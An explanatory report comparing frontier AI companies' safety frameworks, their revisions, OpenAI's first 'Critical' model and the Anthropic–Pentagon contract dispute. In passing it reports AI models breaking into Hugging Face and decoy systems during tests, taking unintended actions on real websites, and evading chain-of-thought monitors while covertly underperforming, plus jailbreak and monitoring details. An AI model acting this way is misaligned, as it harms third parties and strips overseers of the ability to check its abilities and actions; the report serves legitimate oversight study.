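| New types of weapon: the model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that could stop theft by a state |
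| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| Automated research: AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor all critical AI development, research stronger security, test the models' goals and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI's own goals |

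Anthropic's current protections include classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, and has security controls against theft.

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendation it makes for the whole industry on two of the thresholds, known weapons and misaligned AI. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. The gap between what the company thinks is necessary and what it plans to do alone is therefore widest for the most capable models.

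Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also point out that the rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to hacking, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic can still act on risks outside its four thresholds. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026 to improve safeguards against hacking.

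The industry recommendations ask for a "strong argument" because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. A company can adapt an argument to a danger that nobody foresaw. But Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different standards for a good enough argument. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

Applying the threshold for automated research takes a lot of judgement, even though it contains numbers. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency,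 the total gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold isn't met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

Anthropic can count its threshold as met if it expects a doubling, even before observing one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published a statement that, in its view, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than that one model. But the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

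### Risk Reports and the people who approve them

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and on some that only its staff use. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards, state whether it thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

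Risk Reports do not follow the release schedule, so Anthropic can release a model between two of them. It also publishes a system card, which describes a model and its test results, with new releases. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

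Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case that the company's models will not commit serious sabotage on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is only that catastrophic harm from certain hidden flaws is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Listing the claims separately makes it easier for critics to challenge the weakest than if Anthropic published only a verdict. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

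Anthropic's experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They must send their decision to the board and to the company's independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In most cases neither body has to approve it, although the board presumably keeps its usual authority over the chief executive.

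Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the report when the company defends a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. This extra check is sensible, because almost any company in a race could make that argument. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role".

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks large contracts against it and receives complaints about breaches, so there is a risk that the officer will be judging their own decisions. The chief AI officers under Biden's national security framework had a similar mix of duties, with the same risk.

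Anthropic's policy reduces this risk by letting staff report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. The company must investigate and document each report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

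These channels are useful only if staff know enough to notice a problem. Anthropic must give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic restricted access to the complete report because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

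About once a year, a third party must also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not cover whether the company's judgements were right. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. A procedural review should catch the late tests but could easily miss the weak ones, which matter more.

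### When outsiders must see the evidence

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if it both covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted in its public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

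A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company but not reveal its confidential information. The procedure does not require Anthropic to wait for the review before releasing a model, or to follow the reviewers' advice.

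Access to private data can let outside reviewers make a company's public claims more precise. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, drew on the private version of the August report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public report had described leading indicators of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", which a reader could have taken to mean much less than 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

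Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's finding of 10 November makes external review required. Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold includes Risk Reports with external review. But the detailed rule on required reviews applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on models it expects to have later.

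Anthropic has since gone beyond the policy by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and said they would verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun. Evaluators who are present every day could notice things a company leaves out of a report. But version 3.4 does not mention the arrangement, so Anthropic could end it without changing the policy.

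### Goals and promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company must report whether it meets them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company was only moderately confident of meeting this goal by 1 January 2027, but completed it on 6 October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, though a dated public target still gives outsiders something specific to ask about.

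Anthropic has made firmer promises for three situations involving its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own highly capable models as needed until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
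- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. Companies also keep much of their work secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Under the policy, Anthropic may still pause for other reasons, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

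### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model High if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

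Hacking was the first area in which OpenAI applied the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model with the same abilities would not cross one under that policy.

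OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group, makes the decision, and can decide without its advice. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither has to act. This gives OpenAI's directors clearer power over an individual release than Anthropic's policy gives its board. Leadership can also relax the requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

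In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A check at release comes too late for a model that can do damage during testing. The framework's High and Critical levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate tests for each level of biological capability.

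The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Its approach to misaligned AI is more exploratory. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels so that it gets a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

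Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The company can release the model only after an internal governance body accepts the argument. For some models that could speed up AI research, the same requirement applies to large-scale use inside the company. The company also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety.

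| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
| Who can overrule them | The board and trust can refuse approval if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks | The board | The framework names nobody |
| Who outside sees the evidence | The public sees redacted reports; reviewers see nearly complete ones in some cases | The public sees system cards; outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks it necessary | The public sees summaries of tests; governments may hear of serious risks |
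| Does the text require a halt? | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, for release without adequate High safeguards, and for development at Critical until a safeguard standard exists | Yes, for release without an accepted safety case |
| How the policy changes | The chief executive and officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | The advisory group recommends; leadership approves | The company revises it |

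### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs a trial in which volunteers with biology degrees plan how to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous microbe. Half use the model, and the other half use only a search engine. The volunteers with the model make fewer mistakes, but none produces a complete plan. The company's experts disagree about whether the model would seriously help a terrorist.

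At Anthropic, an unclear result would have few consequences by itself. The company's 2024 policy required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, so an unclear result could mean stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, Anthropic plans to keep its current protections anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the release, and the company would have to publish an analysis if the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones. If the experts were worried about entirely new weapons, Anthropic would also need to extend its protections to more kinds of use.

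OpenAI's advisory group would have to recommend whether to treat the model as High. If leadership agreed that it was High, the company could not release the model until it had adequate safeguards. If the group thought the model could help experts create a dangerous new pathogen, it would have to consider whether the model was Critical, which could stop development as well as release.

At Google DeepMind, the result would probably reach the alert threshold. The company would then have to plan a response and find out whether the model had also reached the critical level. If it had, the councils could allow a release only with an acceptable safety case.

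Suppose that, a week before the release, an outside tester finds a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers. OpenAI would have to postpone the release of a High model if the jailbreak made its safeguards inadequate, unless leadership used the exception for competitors' models. Google DeepMind would have to wait if the jailbreak undermined the safety case. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, so releasing the model with weaker protection would break that plan. If the classifiers were still as robust as the originals, the plan would not require a delay, even if the experts thought the original standard was too low for the new model.

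## What did companies do when their own rules became costly?

Companies have usually kept their own rules when the burden was manageable, and loosened or reinterpreted them when it threatened to become very large. In 2025 Anthropic built the stronger safeguards its policy required, but in 2026 it dropped a promise to pause that it had never had to keep. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model "Critical", a level at which its framework can require a halt in development. It had already slowed the work and added safeguards, and it released the model two days after the rating.

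### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to protect such a model against misuse and secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to delay the model.

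Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was over the threshold. Anthropic later explained that its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such studies finish. In unclear cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

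Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers for both users' requests and the model's answers. The evidence is mainly the company's own account, but the claim is plausible because the policy tied the safeguards to a launch that many people in the company wanted. But some competitors built similar classifiers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI was strengthening its biological safeguards in June 2025. Either competitors followed Anthropic's example or large AI companies would have built such filters around then anyway. The policy probably affected how soon Anthropic had good classifiers more than whether it had any.

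The security half of ASL-3 is less impressive. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against some sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Such insiders are very hard to defend against, and the original standard may have been unrealistic. But because Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have delayed Opus 4 to meet the original one.

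Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place alone and at a reasonable cost. The episode therefore shows that the company would accept a real expense, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its position among the leading developers.

### How the frameworks changed

Companies have often revised their frameworks, and many of the revisions covered more risks or added reporting duties. The main rules they loosened were those on what a company must do if it cannot make a model safe enough.

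| Date | Company | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with a ban on further development of any model still rated "critical" after safeguards |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A wider exception for when competitors lack similar safeguards |
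| April 2025 | OpenAI | A similar exception; persuasion leaves the framework, and nuclear risks move to a research list |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrower ASL-3 security |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more pause commitment; new Risk Reports and safety roadmap |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Plan to rewrite the framework |

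The exceptions based on competitors' behavior grew gradually. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in arguing for government action.

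OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has stricter conditions, including that OpenAI rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. That last condition limits how far standards can fall, but the least careful company can still influence everyone else's standard. Neither company appears to have announced using its exception, and Anthropic instead removed the main commitment.

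### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its policy of 24 February 2026, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but cut back its promises about future ones. It replaced its promise of security strong enough to stop theft by a state with a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

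Anthropic may have been planning the rewrite for a long time, but it withdrew a demanding requirement when it was close to having to meet it. Earlier that same month, the company had admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated research. The new Risk Reports can, however, cover some of the same material as an affirmative case.

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone falls behind, and so loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. This justifies continuing only if Anthropic is right that its pause would not lead others to slow down, and that it is safer than the companies that would overtake it. Both claims are hard to check, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in judging itself safer.

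Competition also predated 2026, but by Anthropic's account, help from governments had become less likely. The company had hoped that when models became very dangerous, the danger would be obvious and states would coordinate the safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise that level of security by a certain date, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic had offered to pause if it could not build the safeguards.

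Williams and Freund conclude that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should press for stronger regulation. They thought its efforts fell short of what that argument implied.

Anthropic's second argument is that thresholds with burdensome requirements discourage a company from admitting it has reached them. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply ASL-3 without being sure it had to is weak evidence against this, but those safeguards were manageable. The incentive not to admit reaching a threshold should be much stronger when admitting it would mean stopping work. OpenAI faced something closer to that choice six months after Anthropic changed its policy.

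Some critics who had relied on the promise said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Defenders answered that the policy had always been open to revision, contained an exception, and was mainly meant to encourage regulation. The exception is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. But it does not answer the complaint about reliance, because it was in a footnote and, as Williams and Freund note, the company let people believe the commitment was binding. Those people now have less reason to trust the new promises.

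Williams and Freund's own first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", and they became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the commitment and actually pause, at the risk of falling behind
- keep it but use the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot
- drop it, explain why and publish more about the risks.

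They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If they were right, the commitment restrained Anthropic less than its wording suggested, so dropping it mattered less than it seemed to. But their own suggestions include compromises that the options leave out. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Neither would have forced it to stop while other companies continued. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

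### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

When OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, it had no safeguard standard for the Critical level. At that level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until a standard exists. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, however, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it as its Astra model approached that level for hacking.

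OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of advanced models and its largest training runs, but not every test in which a model could use tools. It later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers, which it had not applied to its own test, would have prevented the incident.

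The response went through several stages:

- After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some Astra training stopped too.
- On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and let the rest continue.
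- On 18 August a significant number of Astra and other hacking-related projects were still on hold, along with the largest planned training run.
- On 28 August it restarted that run under stricter requirements.
- On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework's word is "halt". OpenAI can reply that it had set stricter controls by 7 August, before it gave Astra the Critical rating, so work that met those controls could continue. That reading is possible, but OpenAI had not first written a Critical standard into the framework. It filled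 that gap while it was deciding whether it had complied, and it described the controls in blog posts and a system card, so outsiders have no fixed standard to check them against.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the slowdown still caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Staff were expected to stop an activity if the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

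It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of its framework. The two-week pause followed the break-in, and a company whose model had just attacked another business would probably have stopped some work even without a written rule. One later step is easier to credit to the framework. OpenAI already required monitoring when its more capable models used tools in training and tests. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, seemingly because of the possible rating and not just the break-in.

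### Was Astra safe enough to release?

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk score down to "medium" or below, two levels below "critical". The 2025 version replaced that scale with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its Astra model met this standard. It first limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

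Its tests gave some support for this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a decoy nearby to see whether they would break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

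The monitoring results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. In one experiment, testers told each model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly.

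In most of these tests, people had told the model to evade the monitors, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the decoy. But OpenAI needs to know a model's real abilities to decide which threshold it has reached. If a model can hide its abilities, every later rating is less certain, including a finding that it is below a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute could not finish testing the model on longer autonomous tasks, and noted that its time had been limited.

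OpenAI published all of this on the day of the release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) listed the decline in monitorability among its main points. The framework does not require an outsider to agree that the safeguards are sufficient, so the company's leadership could release the model despite these weaknesses.

In its 17 November system card for the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first released model to reach High for AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, praised OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were most needed. OpenAI found both models worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than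 its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

These ratings help test Anthropic's claim about honesty. The High rating for self-improvement was easy to admit, because the framework requires only security controls that the model already needed for its hacking abilities. A Critical rating could stop development, so a future decision about that level would be a much harder test. The announcement of 7 August is better evidence against Anthropic's claim, since OpenAI made it while it still had work to lose. But a company that had just caused a public security incident might have found it riskier to deny the danger than to admit it.

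The break-in has also changed where OpenAI applies its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after GPT-6.2, starts with containing models in isolated environments during research, before OpenAI considers releasing them.

### Restraint that no rule required

Some of the clearest examples of restraint came from managers' decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The company's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it did not require this restriction.

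In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension also looks like a response to incidents, since none of the policy's four thresholds concerns internet access during tests. It made some realistic tests harder to run but did not stop the company from releasing models.

These decisions make it harder to credit safety frameworks when companies show restraint under a rule, because the same managers, with the same worries about liability and reputation, might have done much the same without the rule. But a framework can help indirectly by giving a company staff and tests that find problems the framework doesn't list. For example, a company whose policy has no hacking threshold may still have learned how well a model could hack from staff it hired to carry out that policy.

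### Missing safety documents

Companies have not always published safety reports on time, even though doing so is far less of a burden than pausing. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the initial release as experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later.

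OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. In the framework it published the next day, OpenAI promised safety results for "major deployments" and left its own advisory group to decide whether an unclear case is covered. GPT-4.1 may well have added little danger, so OpenAI had a better excuse than Google, whose model was among the most capable available.

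In both cases the company relied on a label, much as some civilian agencies do when they decide that a system is not high-impact. Complying would probably have caused a delay, and a few weeks matter a great deal in a close race. Neither company faced an obvious penalty for leaving out documents that it could publish later.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual cases can mislead, because people notice dramatic failures more than routine compliance. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

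The method measures what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps quiet about it would get a low score. Some secrecy about security is sensible. A score of zero means that outsiders have no evidence of compliance, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The commitments were also broader than the companies' later safety frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting measures that a competitor had already written down.

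That study assessed the text of the rules, so a company that ignored a strict framework could outscore one that fully followed a modest framework. Neither study can measure restraint directly, since that would require knowing what each company would have done without its promises. To find out, researchers would need internal records of delayed launches, safeguards added late and abandoned releases, and companies publish very little of this.

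## What happened when the Pentagon and a supplier had conflicting rules?

The Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic rather than accept its rules. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth responded by labelling it a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether he could do that, but neither required the Pentagon to keep buying Claude on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic later estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, which makes this a rare case of a company keeping a rule after it became very expensive.

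### The two rules

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required officials to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a further instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

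Anthropic's rule was part of the usage policy that its military customers agreed to. The military version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans. It could not see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the military had it.

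Until late 2025, the Pentagon accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### From negotiation to lawsuit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude; Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps the two bans |
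| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses publicly |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the risk label; OpenAI reaches its own deal with the Pentagon |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
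| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation |
| 5 June | Trump signs NSPM-11 |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

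At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the bans. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is too important to do without.

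Trump announced his order more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Agencies with no part in the dispute, such as the Treasury, also dropped Claude. But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

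### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits its use of AI and that the Pentagon should write any further rules itself. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

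Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. No commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei said the company based these limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

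The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make, since manufacturers often say what their products are unfit for. A ban on lawful surveillance is closer to a judgement about what the law should be, and it is less obvious why a company should make that judgement for the government.

The Pentagon's argument was weakest on autonomous weapons, because the main limits specific to them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On a literal reading, that could include parts of Directive 3000.09.

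In June, about three months after the designation, Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to rely on internal rules that could change, so the company had good reason to want its own limit in the contract. But this does not answer the democratic argument, because an elected government is entitled to revise its own policies.

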